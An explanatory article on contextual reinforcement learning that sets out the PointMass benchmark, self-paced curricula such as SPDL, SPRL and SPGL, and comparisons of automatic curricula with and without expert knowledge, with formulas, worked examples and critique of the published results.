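# Target-seeking curricula and space-covering training sets in contextual reinforcement learning

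## What is contextual reinforcement learning, and who chooses the training instances?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent picks actions according to a rule called its policy, written π. The return is the sum of the rewards from one attempt at the task, called an episode. Most methods discount later rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts γ^t as much as an immediate one, with γ a little below 1. A value function gives the return the agent can expect from a state if it follows its current policy. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return.

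The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a rule for rewards, and a distribution over starting states. One MDP describes one environment, and for a long time researchers tested each agent on only one environment. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that popular benchmarks score an agent in the same environment it trained in, and that the resulting policies often do badly on slightly altered versions.

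Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, give a simple demonstration. They trained an agent on the default version of Pendulum, a beginner's exercise in balancing a swinging rod, and then multiplied one physical setting at a time by factors from 0.1 to 2.2. Changing the range of starting angles made little difference. Changing gravity, the rod's length, the speed limit or the simulator's time step broke the policy over parts of the range. (Some of those variants may be impossible for any agent, so not every low score is the policy's fault.)

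### A family of tasks

Contextual reinforcement learning treats variants of a task as members of one family. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines a contextual MDP as a tuple (C, S, A, M). C is the set of possible contexts, S and A are the states and actions that the whole family shares, and M is a function that maps each context c to an ordinary MDP with its own dynamics, rewards and starting states. Its motivating example is a website whose visitors respond differently to the same page depending on their age, location and device.

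A context is the list of numbers that describes one variant of the task, and an instance is the variant that those numbers produce. The instance space is the full range of contexts that a designer considers possible. In the basic model, the context changes only between episodes.

The goal is a high return on average over contexts. Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

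$$J(\mu,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r_c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The inner expectation is the return on a single instance. The outer one averages these returns over instances, weighted by the distribution μ. When the designer has only a finite set of instances 𝓘, the outer expectation becomes a plain average, 1/|𝓘| times the sum of the returns. *Self-Paced Context Evaluation for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Eimer, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2021) uses this form. Both formulas measure average return, so a policy can score well while failing completely on instances that carry little weight, and much of the disagreement about training methods is about who sets those weights.

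Whether the agent can see the context also matters. In *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, Biedenkapp (2026) gives a toy example with a binary context and a binary action, where the reward is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An agent that cannot observe the context has no way to find the right action. Benjamins and colleagues prove more generally that only policies that take the context as input are guaranteed to include one that is optimal across a whole contextual MDP.

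They also trained one agent on 64 pole lengths in CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, without telling it the length. It completed around 40% fewer episodes than specialists trained on one length each. In their experiments, giving agents the context helped a simulated walker a great deal but made no meaningful difference to average performance on Pendulum.

### PointMass

PointMass, a small simulated task, has become a common test for these ideas. Klink and colleagues specify it in full, and *Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a version of it.

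A point mass starts at position (0, 3) on a square floor that runs from −4 to 4 in each direction. It has to reach (0, −3). A wall along the line y = 0 stands in the way, with a single gate in it. The state holds the mass's position and velocity, and the action is a pair of forces, one sideways and one lengthways. Three numbers make up the context:

- the position of the gate along the wall, from −4 to 4
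- the width of the gate, from 0.5 to 8
- the friction of the floor, from 0 to 4

Friction acts as drag, so acceleration equals the force minus friction times velocity. At friction 0 the mass keeps sliding until the agent pushes against it, and at friction 4 it slows down quickly by itself.

The reward at each step is exp(−0.6d), where d is the distance to the destination. It is about 0.03 at the start, 0.17 at the middle of the wall and 1 at the destination. Hitting the wall ends the episode, which otherwise lasts at most 100 steps. An agent can therefore collect a modest reward at every step by stopping just short of the wall, but it gets nothing more if it tries for the gate and misses. When Klink and colleagues trained directly on a hard instance, they saw policies that moved the mass up to the wall and never through the gate.

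Instances vary widely in difficulty. The start and destination are both at x = 0, so the mass can go straight down whenever the gate's distance from the centre is no more than half its width. This holds for about 53% of contexts drawn uniformly from the ranges above. The instance that Klink and colleagues chose as their goal is at the other extreme. Its gate is 0.5 wide and centred at 2.5, so the opening runs from 2.25 to 2.75, and the floor has no friction. The mass must swing out to the side, pass through the narrow gap and come back, with only its own forces to brake it.

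### Four decisions about instances

Someone has to choose which instances the agent trains on and which it is tested on. This involves four separate decisions, and published comparisons often change several of them at once.

The target distribution, μ in the formula above, is the distribution over contexts on which the designer wants the agent to perform well. An expert normally chooses it. In PointMass, Klink and colleagues set it to a normal distribution around the hard instance, with standard deviations of 0.004 for the gate's position, 0.00375 for its width and 0.002 for friction. In practice that is a single instance. An instance with the gate at 2.4 instead of 2.5 is 25 standard deviations away, so it is off-target, meaning that the target distribution gives it almost no probability.

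The test distribution is the distribution over contexts used to evaluate the trained agent. Benchmarks usually make it equal to the target distribution, so the two are easy to confuse. But they can differ. For example, a designer can target a gate 0.5 wide, and an evaluator can then test the agent on gates of every width.

The simplest rule for ordering training instances is round robin, which cycles through a fixed set in arbitrary order. Uniform sampling draws each new context from the instance space with equal probability. A curriculum changes the instances as training proceeds, for example from wide gates to narrow ones. Kirk and colleagues allow for this in their formal problem statement by letting the learning algorithm adjust how often each training context comes up, provided it never samples outside the training set. The designer may fix the order in advance or use a rule that sets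 it based on the agent's progress.

The last decision is whether to draw training instances from a generator or a finite set, though circumstances often settle this for the designer. An instance generator is a simulator that can produce unlimited instances for any context. PointMass has one, since any three numbers in range define a playable task. Other fields have only a finite set of instances. In *Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Biedenkapp, Bozkurt and colleagues (2020) train agents to adjust an algorithm's settings while it runs, so each instance is a concrete problem for that algorithm to solve. They write that an agent trained on too few instances is likely to overfit, but running all of them takes too much computation.

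*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training on a small number of instances typically yields a policy that scores far higher on those instances than on new ones, even when the training instances come from the test distribution. Some benchmarks limit the number of training instances on purpose. In Procgen, a suite of video games with procedurally generated levels, agents usually train on 200 levels and are then tested on the full distribution.

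To see that these decisions are independent, suppose the target and test distributions are both uniform over the PointMass ranges, and a designer sets up four training runs of equal length.

| Run | Target and test | Order | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | uniform | arbitrary | 100 fixed instances |
| B | uniform | widest gates first | 100 fixed instances |
| C | uniform | arbitrary | generator |
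| D | uniform | widest gates first | generator |

D differs from A in both the order and the supply of instances, so if D beats A, we can't tell which difference was responsible. Comparing B with A isolates the effect of order, and comparing C with A isolates the effect of supply. Eimer and colleagues' comparison of methods on hard PointMass instances had this problem, because the curriculum could sample as many instances as it needed while the other methods had 100.

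The other two decisions can change while these two stay fixed. You can test the trained agent from run A on narrow gates only, without retraining it. The target can change too. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Self-Paced Learning with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a close relative of PointMass in a "precision" and a "global" setting, which differ in the target distribution but share the same wall, mass and controllers.

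### Inside and outside the training range

After training, an agent will probably meet instances it didn't train on. Kirk and colleagues classify these by where they lie relative to the training contexts. Suppose an agent trains on PointMass with gate widths from 2 to 8 and friction from 1 to 4, each varying independently. A test with width 5 and friction 2 falls inside the training range, even if the agent never met that exact pair, so performing well on it requires interpolation. A test with width 1 and friction 2 requires extrapolation because the width is outside its training range. With width 1 and friction 0, both values are out of range, which is harder still.

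There is an in-between case, combinatorial interpolation. If the widths had varied only at friction 1, and friction only at width 8, then width 3 with friction 3 would combine two familiar values in an unfamiliar way. (The survey also describes this case as lying within the convex hull of the training contexts, but its own worked example falls outside that hull. "Familiar values, new combination" is the more useful reading.)

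Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect an ordinary policy to extrapolate correctly to values it has never encountered. They think success will require something extra, such as built-in knowledge about the variation or adaptation at test time. Benjamins and colleagues found somewhat better results in CartPole experiments that varied the pole's length and the time between control updates. Agents trained on a full rectangle of these two values did fairly well inside it and kept working over fairly large areas beyond it, but they could not reliably handle new combinations. Agents can therefore succeed outside the training range, at least in a task this simple, but that success is not dependable. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) still distinguishes interpolation from extrapolation, evaluating agents on a separate set for each.

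The training instances, and therefore whoever chose them, determine where interpolation ends. An agent trained only on the narrow PointMass target has to extrapolate to nearly every other gate. Training on instances spread over the whole space lets an agent interpolate nearly everywhere, but it may never have practised the instance its designer cares about most. If 100 contexts are drawn uniformly from the PointMass ranges, the chance that at least one falls within two standard deviations of Klink and colleagues' target on all three numbers is about one in five million. An agent trained on such a sample can pass the narrow gate only by applying what it learned from wider or nearer ones.

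A designer can train an agent towards the instances that matter most or try to cover everything that might occur. Self-paced deep reinforcement learning (SPDL) takes the first approach, using a curriculum that moves towards a given target distribution. It depends on an expert having picked the right target. Self-paced context evaluation (SPaCE) takes the second approach, ordering a fixed set of instances by changes in the agent's value estimates. It needs no target, but the instances must be close enough together for skills to carry over from one to the next.

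## How does a self-paced curriculum move training towards a target distribution?

An agent trained directly on the hard PointMass instance learns to stop at the wall, but one that starts with wide gates can learn to go through them. Some of that skill carries over to slightly narrower gates. SPDL automates this progression. The designer supplies a starting distribution and a target distribution, and the algorithm uses the agent's results to choose the distributions in between.

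Self-paced curricula come from self-paced learning in supervised machine learning, where a model first trains on examples on which its error is already small and adds harder ones as a threshold rises. SPDL replaces the selected examples with a distribution over contexts.

### Trading return against distance from the target

Write μ for the target distribution, as before, and p for the distribution that supplies the training contexts. Training without a curriculum fixes p = μ and adjusts only the policy π. SPDL adjusts both:

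$$\max_{p,\,\pi}\; J(p,\pi)-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\mu),\qquad \alpha\ge 0.$$

The first term is the expected return on contexts drawn from p. Alone, it would let p settle on whichever instances the agent finds easiest. The second term is a penalty that uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(c)}{\mu(c)}\right].$$

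The divergence between the training distribution p and the target distribution μ is zero when the two are identical, and large when p often produces contexts that are very unlikely under μ. The weight α sets how much return the algorithm gives up to bring p closer to μ. At α = 0, the target has no influence. As α grows, p has to match μ more closely, until the agent is training on the original objective.

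*A Probabilistic Interpretation of Self-Paced Learning with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* derives the best training distribution p for a fixed policy. Each context's probability is proportional to μ(c)·exp(J(c)/α), where μ is the target distribution and J(c) is the policy's expected return on context c. Compared with μ, p therefore gives more weight to contexts where the policy currently does well. This effect is strong when α is small and weakens as α grows, so that p approaches μ.

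The same paper proves what alternating between p and π amounts to. If l is the loss on an instance (low return means high loss), the policy is in effect minimising the average of α(1 − exp(−l/α)) over the target distribution, instead of the average of l. This flattens large losses. With α = 1, cutting a loss from 1 to 0 improves the transformed objective by 0.63, but cutting it from 6 to 5 improves it by only 0.004. Instances on which the agent is hopeless therefore have almost no effect on training until the agent gets better at them or α rises, which makes it less likely that they trap the policy in a poor solution early on. (The proof does not cover the limit on step size that the practical algorithm adds.)

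### One iteration of the algorithm

Klink and colleagues optimise the policy and the distribution in turn. One iteration has four steps:

1. Draw K contexts from p and run the current policy on each.
2. Improve the policy on those episodes with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, leaving p unchanged.
3. Use the agent's value function to estimate the return from the starting state of each sampled instance.
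4. Hold the policy fixed and choose a new training distribution p′.

The new distribution is the one that maximises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p'(c_k)}{p(c_k)}\,V(c_k)-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p'\,\|\,\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p'\,\|\,p)\le\epsilon.$$

Here V(c) is the estimated return on context c. The ratio p′/p reweights the contexts already sampled, so the algorithm can estimate the average return under a new distribution without running new episodes.

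The constraint limits how far p can move in one iteration. The value function is a learned estimate and may be badly wrong about contexts that p rarely produces, so a large step could move p towards contexts where the policy wouldn't get the predicted return. Small steps also keep each new batch of instances close to ones the policy can already handle.

In the experiments p is a normal (Gaussian) distribution, so the algorithm only has to choose a mean and a covariance, and both KL terms have exact formulas. But a Gaussian has only one peak, so p can't concentrate on two separate groups of easy instances at once. The 2021 paper calls this a major limitation, likely to be most harmful when the context has many dimensions.

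When the target is narrow, the normal distribution p tends to shrink too early. A very narrow p can move only slowly, because even a small shift of its mean uses up the whole KL allowance. The experiments therefore use a lower bound on p's standard deviations. In PointMass, this bound is 50 times the target's standard deviations and applies until the KL divergence to the target drops below 8,000, which happens roughly when the target lies within one standard deviation of p's mean.

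The last ingredient is α. After each round of policy training, the algorithm sets

$$\alpha=\zeta\,\frac{\bar R}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\mu)},$$

where R̄ is the average discounted return in the latest batch and ζ (zeta) is a constant that the designer picks. This makes the penalty at the current distribution equal to ζ times the average return. An agent that does well gets a stronger pull towards the target, and one that starts to fail gets a weaker pull. This is what makes the curriculum self-paced.

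Dividing by the KL divergence also adjusts α to the scale of the divergence. With the PointMass settings, the divergence between the starting distribution and the target is about 1.6 million, so a suitable α would be hard to pick by hand. But the rule works only if the average return is positive. A negative average would make α negative, and the objective would then reward moving away from the target.

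The designer also chooses how long to keep α at zero at the start, so that p can first shift towards instances the agent can manage. Even this first shift requires a policy with some competence. In a harder task with a simulated four-legged robot, Klink and colleagues kept p fixed for about the first 40 iterations, because the robot needed that long just to reach the wall, and until then wide and narrow gates looked equally difficult.

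### One step in one dimension

Suppose the context is a single number, the width of the gate, and ignore any limits on it. The training distribution p is normal with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. The target is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. For two normal distributions the KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\mu)=\ln\frac{\sigma_\mu}{\sigma_p}+\frac{\sigma_p^2+(m_p-m_\mu)^2}{2\sigma_\mu^2}-\frac12,$$

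where m and σ are the means and standard deviations. Here that gives −0.69 + 26.5 − 0.5, or about 25.3.

Suppose the agent's expected return is 1 + c on a gate of width c, so wider gates give higher returns. The average return under p is then 5. With ζ = 1.6, the top of the range Klink and colleagues used for PointMass, α = 1.6 × 5 / 25.3 ≈ 0.316.

Lowering the mean by 0.1 reduces the average return by 0.1, but it also reduces the KL divergence to about 23.9, which cuts the penalty by about 0.44. The penalty falls by more than the return, so the distribution moves towards narrower gates.

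The step limit decides how far. With ε = 0.05 and the standard deviation held at 1, the mean can move by at most √(2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.32, so it goes from 4 to 3.68. The average return drops to 4.68, the divergence drops to 21.1, and the objective rises from −3.0 to −2.0. (If the standard deviation were free as well, it would shrink a little, because that also lowers the penalty.)

The agent then trains on the new distribution. If practice brings its average return back up to 5, the next α is 8 / 21.1 ≈ 0.38, which pulls the distribution more strongly towards the target. α has to grow for the mean to reach the target. With α fixed at 0.316 and the same returns, the mean would settle short of the target, at about 1.29, where the return gained by moving slightly towards wider gates would equal the added penalty.

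The distribution can also move back towards wider gates. With α = 0, as in the opening iterations, the mean would rise to 4.32, because returns are higher for wide gates. At α = 0.316, the mean would also rise if the return fell by more than about 4.4 per unit of width as gates got narrower. The agent would then train on easier gates until it improved.

### Results on narrow targets

In PointMass, SPDL followed much the same pattern. It first trained agents on wide gates in many positions, then narrowed the gate and shifted it towards the target. In some runs it narrowed the gate before moving it, and in others it did both together.

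Klink and colleagues compared SPDL with training on the target alone, with uniform sampling, and with two other automatic curricula, neither of which takes a target distribution as input. ALP-GMM picks instances on which the agent's performance is changing fastest. GoalGAN generates instances of intermediate difficulty, judged by how often the agent succeeds. The table gives the average final reward on the target over 20 runs for two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. In the two-dimensional version, friction is fixed at its target value of 0, so only the gate's position and width vary.

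| Training method | PPO, 3 dimensions | PPO, 2 dimensions | SAC, 3 dimensions | SAC, 2 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPDL | 9.35 | 9.02 | 4.43 | 4.69 |
| Target alone | 2.46 | 2.47 | 2.26 | 2.23 |
| ALP-GMM | 2.34 | 5.24 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| GoalGAN | 0.50 | 1.39 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.53 | 1.34 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

The first two rows give the most controlled comparison. Both methods have the same target, test and simulator, and differ only in which instances the agent trains on. With PPO, that difference nearly quadruples the reward. Comparisons with the other three rows are less controlled because those methods, unlike SPDL, aren't given the test distribution.

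Uniform sampling scores well below training on the target alone, but it did not produce more timid agents. Agents trained on the target alone waited at the wall and kept the modest reward for doing so, while agents trained with the other curricula more often tried to pass through the gate and crashed. Some ALP-GMM agents did get through.

A year later, *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Self-Paced Learning with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* reran the experiment. With PPO in three dimensions, the results changed little and SPDL kept its large advantage, scoring 8.45 against 2.43 for ALP-GMM and 0.67 for uniform sampling. With SAC, the gap narrowed a lot. In three dimensions, SPDL scored 6.85 and ALP-GMM 4.68. In two dimensions, SPDL scored 5.67, ALP-GMM 5.11 and uniform sampling 4.99, with standard errors of 0.7 or 0.8, which are too large to tell the three methods apart. The later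 SAC runs updated the policy every five simulator steps instead of every step, which suggests that part of SPDL's original lead with SAC depended on the algorithm's settings.

The second narrow-target test replaces the point mass with a four-legged robot, Ant, which has to walk through a gate in a wall. The gate's position ranges from −10 to 10 and its width from 3 to 13. The target is a gate 3 wide at −8, and the starting distribution centres on a gate 8 wide, straight ahead. The reward includes a penalty for effort, and agents that trained only on the target mostly learned to stand still.

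SPDL agents learned to walk through the gate, and GoalGAN agents did too, though less reliably. Agents trained with ALP-GMM or uniform sampling sometimes got through, but so inefficiently that their reward was no better than that of agents that barely moved. Klink and colleagues ran Ant only with PPO, because the other algorithms could not use the parallel simulator, so this result does not show whether the SAC gap would narrow here as well.

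Both tests use a single hard instance as the target. On a ball-catching task with a broad target, all the curricula did about equally well.

### Why extra dimensions hurt methods without a target

With PPO, adding friction to the context lowers ALP-GMM's score from 5.24 to 2.34 and uniform sampling's from 1.34 to 0.53, while SPDL's score hardly changes. Klink and colleagues suspect that the first two methods do worse because they do not use the target distribution. They spread training over the whole instance space, and each added dimension shrinks the share of that space near the target.

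Uniform sampling over the PointMass ranges produces an instance near the target about once in 120 draws, if "near" means that the gate's position and width are each within 0.5 of the target's. If friction also varies and must be within 0.25 of the target's value, the rate falls to about once in 1,920 draws. SPDL ends up close to the target however many dimensions there are, because its KL penalty pulls the sampling distribution towards the target in every dimension.

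The geometry is certainly right, but the experiments are weak evidence that it explains the scores. They compare only two and three dimensions. Removing friction not only shrinks the space but also fixes one coordinate at exactly the target's value, which gives the other methods part of the target from the start. GoalGAN also doesn't follow the pattern with SAC, since its score rose with the third dimension in both papers, from 0.72 to 1.08 in the first and from 1.34 to 2.14 in the second.

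An earlier experiment also fits this account poorly. A simulated robot arm had to reach a point on a table while avoiding two obstacles of varying size, and the target distribution was again narrow. GoalGAN and a similar method, SAGG-RIAC, usually found the same solution as the target-seeking curriculum, but more slowly. The 2021 paper calls this surprising. Perhaps a narrow target hurts these methods badly only when the skills they practise elsewhere don't transfer to it.

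### From the 2019 version to the 2026 variant

That robot-arm experiment comes from SPDL's predecessor, SPRL. *Self-Paced Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Klink, Belousov and colleagues, 2019) introduced SPRL, with the same trade-off between return and KL divergence and the ζ rule for α. SPRL is episodic. Its policy picks all the parameters of a simple controller at the start of an episode, rather than an action at every step, and receives only the total reward.

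SPRL updates the policy and the context distribution together, using C-REPS, an existing method that limits how much both can change per iteration. The first test was a gate task with 14 controller parameters, run 40 times. With a very narrow, off-centre gate as the target, ordinary C-REPS and the evolutionary optimiser CMA-ES both got stuck in a solution that did not reach the goal, but SPRL avoided it. With a broad range of gates as the target, SPRL learned faster than the others. In another task, a robot had to swing a ball into a cup, with a reward only for success. SPRL began with larger cups and shrank them, and the resulting movements worked on a real robot after some fine-tuning. The published success curves for this task cover only the best 10 of 20 runs, so they make the result look somewhat better than it was.

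SPRL's episodic design does not scale to neural networks. The policy network for Ant has 6,464 parameters, and fitting a normal distribution over all of them, as SPRL requires, took up to 25 minutes per update. SPDL updates the policy separately from the context distribution, so the policy can learn from every step with any standard algorithm. On PointMass with a small network, SPRL needed up to 800 iterations to reach an average reward of 5, by which point SPDL with the same network had reached about 8.

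The 2021 paper then replaced the ζ rule, which is sensitive to the value of ζ. The curriculum progresses slowly if ζ is too small, and if ζ is too large, the distribution reaches the target before the agent is ready and the final policy is poor. Under the new rule, the designer sets a minimum average return, V_LB. Each iteration moves p as close to the target as it can while keeping the estimated average return above V_LB and staying within the step limit. If the agent's return falls below V_LB, p stays where it is until the agent recovers.

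Final rewards under the two rules did not differ significantly, but the threshold rule often learned faster. With PPO on three-dimensional PointMass, it took an average of 120 iterations to reach a common reward level, compared with 165 for the other rule. With SAC in two dimensions, it took 59 compared with 134.

Researchers have since applied the objective to other kinds of context. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to train policies that still work when the environment differs from the one they trained in. The context is the size of the difference that the policy must withstand, and the target is a single value. The KL divergence between two distinct points is infinite, so the method puts a normal distribution around each point. The curriculum then only has to choose one number per update. Other successors replace the KL divergence with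 optimal transport distances.

*Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the normal distribution and the performance threshold but changes how the algorithm computes each update. SPDL runs a numerical optimiser every time it updates p. The new method, SPGL, replaces the objective and constraints with approximations that are accurate for small steps, and updates the mean and the spread separately, so that the simplified problem has an exact solution. SPGL can only stretch or shrink the target's covariance along each dimension, so p has two parameters per dimension.

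At each update, if the agent meets the threshold, SPGL moves the mean towards the target as far as the threshold and the step limit allow. Otherwise, it moves the mean towards the contexts with the highest estimated returns. In the one-dimensional example above, with a threshold of 4, SPGL would move the mean from 4 to 3.68, as SPDL did. With a threshold of 5, it could not yet make this move, because the expected return would fall to 4.68.

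SPGL also reverses the KL divergence, measuring D(μ‖p) instead of D(p‖μ). In the example, SPDL's divergence falls when p gets narrower, whereas SPGL's starts at about 6.4 and falls when p gets wider, because it penalises p for giving too little probability to contexts that are likely under the target. It therefore counteracts the premature narrowing that SPDL needed a floor to prevent.

The experiments compare SPGL with SPDL and with training on the target alone, using PPO throughout. In one PointMass setup, the target is narrow and the agent can't observe the context. In the other, the agent can observe the context and the target gate's position varies widely. In Lunar Lander, the agent lands a spacecraft under varying gravity, wind and turbulence, which it can't observe.

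| Task | Target alone | SPDL | SPGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMass, narrow target | 17.09 (37%) | 22.16 (99%) | 22.64 (100%) |
| PointMass, varied gate position | 17.31 (37.5%) | 22.57 (99.9%) | 22.25 (98.4%) |
| Lunar Lander | 246.55 (89%) | 252.59 (88%) | 256.29 (90%) |

The figures are average rewards, with success rates in brackets. Both curricula clearly beat training on the target alone in PointMass. SPGL and SPDL do not differ significantly on any of the three tasks (p = 0.071, 0.359 and 0.373). The paper's statement that SPGL significantly outperforms all other methods on Lunar Lander is therefore wrong about SPDL. SPGL was significantly better than SPDL on ball catching, with a success rate of 31% against 21%.

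The number of runs also looks small. The second row has a success rate of 37.5% with a standard error of 17.12, which is exactly what eight runs would give if three always succeeded and five always failed.

The main advantage claimed for SPGL is that it needs less computation, which is plausible because evaluating a formula takes less than running an optimiser. But the paper reports only rewards and success rates, not running times, so the size of the saving is unknown.

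The paper also proves that p eventually reaches the target as long as the agent can keep meeting the threshold. Its claim that SPGL would do no worse than training on the target alone even if the agent couldn't do so doesn't follow, because an agent that never meets the threshold stays on easy instances and may never practise the target. In the 2020 PointMass results, agents trained by uniform sampling scored 0.53 on the target, below the 2.46 scored by agents trained on the target alone.

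## What must an expert specify, and what happens when that knowledge is missing?

To run SPDL on PointMass, a designer has to know that wide gates are easy for an untrained agent, that the narrow off-centre gate is the target, and roughly how strongly to weight the curriculum's move from the easy gates towards the target. Other curricula require different knowledge, and a few require almost none.

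### What experts can provide

The most detailed input an expert can give is a complete order of tasks, such as gates 8 wide, then 4, then 2, then 0.5, with a rule for when to move on. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GACL*, report that robotics still relies mostly on hand-made curricula, which take a lot of engineering and can reflect subjective or poor choices. Experts normally write these curricula, and the survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) found very little research on how non-experts would write them.

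To specify an order, the expert needs a difficulty measure, a rule that ranks instances from easy to hard. Gate width works if nothing else varies. When the context has several numbers, it may be unclear which of two instances is harder. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Li and Hutter, 2026) gives the example of a legged robot that must walk slowly on stairs and run fast on gravel. Nobody can say in advance which will be harder for the robot.

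An expert who can't rank every context by difficulty may still know one region where a beginner will succeed, and can supply it as an initial distribution. This takes much less knowledge than a full ranking.

A target distribution is a different input because it describes what the designer wants, however difficult that is. Designers don't always know this precisely. Wang and colleagues note that the conditions a robot will face are often only partly known.

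The expert can also set a mastery threshold, the return above which an instance counts as solved. This requires some understanding of the reward. In PointMass, an agent that waits just short of the wall for most of an episode can collect more than 10 in undiscounted reward, so with a threshold of 10, this failure would count as mastery.

Romac, Portelas and colleagues (2021), in *TeachMyAgent*, a benchmark for automatic curricula, classify seven methods by whether they use an initial distribution, a target distribution or a mastery threshold:

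- RIAC splits the instance space into boxes and favours those where the agent is improving fastest. It uses none of the three.
- ALP-GMM and Covar-GMM also follow changes in the agent's returns. They require nothing, but can use an initial distribution.
- GoalGAN requires a mastery threshold to count the agent's successes. An initial distribution is optional.
- Setter-Solver trains one network to generate instances and another to predict whether the agent will solve them. It requires a mastery threshold and can use a target.
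- ADR starts from a single instance and widens its range as the agent masters the edges. It requires an easy starting instance and a mastery threshold.
- SPDL requires an initial distribution and a target, but no threshold.

The SPDL entry describes the original version. The later version, which replaces ζ with a minimum average return, also needs a reward threshold. All seven methods also depend on an expert to set the bounds of the instance space, a decision the classification leaves out.

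### Difficulty computed from the agent

A curriculum can avoid expert rankings by estimating difficulty from the agent's own results. Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do this with a method called ProCuRL. Let p(c) be the agent's current chance of solving instance c, and p\*(c) the best chance that any policy could have. ProCuRL favours instances with a high value of

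$$p(c)\,\big(p^*(c)-p(c)\big).$$

The score is zero on instances the agent never solves and on instances where it has nothing left to learn. If p\* is 1, the score peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and drops to 0.09 when it succeeds nine times in ten.

The rule comes from an analysis of a very simple learner on one-step tasks with two possible actions. For that learner, the expected progress from practising an instance is 2ηp(1 − p/p\*), where η is the learning rate. This also peaks at p = p\*/2. But the analysis assumes that practice on one instance does not affect any other, whereas the curriculum starts with wide gates because the skill does carry over. Tzannetos and colleagues leave related tasks to future work.

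In practice nobody knows p\*, so the method sets it to 1 everywhere. Suppose that, because of chance, even a perfect policy succeeds only 30% of the time on some instance. An agent that already succeeds 30% of the time can't improve there, but the formula still gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, close to the maximum. The method therefore relies on a hidden piece of expert knowledge, that a perfect policy would always succeed on every instance.

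Measuring p can also take many extra steps. Tzannetos and colleagues trained agents for a million steps on a pool of 100 PointMass instances, with a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and 0 otherwise. Selecting instances at random gave an average reward of 0.36. When ProCuRL estimated p by running the agent on the instances, the average rose to 0.84, but the extra attempts brought the total to 17.4 million steps. Estimating p from the agent's value function took no extra steps and gave an average of 0.71.

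They also tested each half of the score separately. Always favouring hard instances gave 0.01. Always favouring easy ones gave 0.50 on PointMass, but only 0.11 on a grid puzzle with 24,000 instances, where random selection reached 0.64. Easy instances are a good starting point, but a curriculum that keeps favouring them can do far worse than random selection.

*Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that signals computed by the agent depend on its current policy and are sensitive to noise. The dependence is partly intended, since an instance gets easier as the agent improves. Noise is the more serious worry, but in one test ProCuRL still worked with noise of up to 0.2 in value estimates that range from 0 to 1.

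### Seven curricula with and without expert knowledge

Romac and colleagues tested what happens when expert input is missing. Their main environment, Stump Tracks, is an obstacle course where a simulated walker must get past a row of stumps. The context is the stumps' height, normally 0 to 3, and their spacing, 0 to 6.

They trained agents for 20 million steps with each of the seven curricula, or with uniform sampling, which they call Random. They then counted how many of 100 test instances each agent mastered, meaning that its return exceeded 230, enough to show that it had got to the last part of the course. The test instances covered the normal ranges evenly. Five variants of the set-up each made the curriculum's job harder in a different way:

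- Mostly impossible: stump heights go up to 9, and almost 80% of instances are beyond the walker.
- Mostly trivial: heights start at −3, and any negative height counts as zero, so half the instances have almost no obstacle.
- Forgetting: the experimenters wipe the agent's networks and memory every 7 million steps, so that it has to start again twice.
- Rugged: they cut the instance space into pieces and shuffle them, which scatters easy and hard instances.
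- Varied agents: the same curriculum has to train two different bodies, each with two learning algorithms.

Each variant ran at three levels of expert knowledge, with 32 runs per method (128 for varied agents). With no knowledge, a curriculum received only the bounds of the space, and ADR, GoalGAN and Setter-Solver could not run. The low level added the mastery threshold. At both levels, methods that needed an initial distribution got one in a random place. At the high level, the initial distribution was in an easy place, centred on stumps of height 0 spaced 6 apart.

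The table gives the average percentage of test instances mastered, first with low knowledge and then with high.

| Method | Mostly impossible | Mostly trivial | Forgetting | Rugged | Varied agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.0 | 18.0 | 27.8 | 30.3 | 22.3 |
| ADR | 7.8 → 45.3 | 22.2 → 32.5 | 21.2 → 39.8 | 17.0 → 17.0 | 15.6 → 32.3 |
| GoalGAN | 12.7 → 39.7 | 38.4 → 45.6 | 9.3 → 23.4 | 34.7 → 41.2 | 16.2 → 27.5 |
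| Setter-Solver | 25.3 → 28.2 | 35.5 → 33.7 | 33.9 → 37.4 | 31.6 → 34.7 | 25.4 → 24.0 |
| ALP-GMM | 43.5 → 48.4 | 43.0 → 44.3 | 41.6 → 43.0 | 44.2 → 42.5 | 31.3 → 29.8 |
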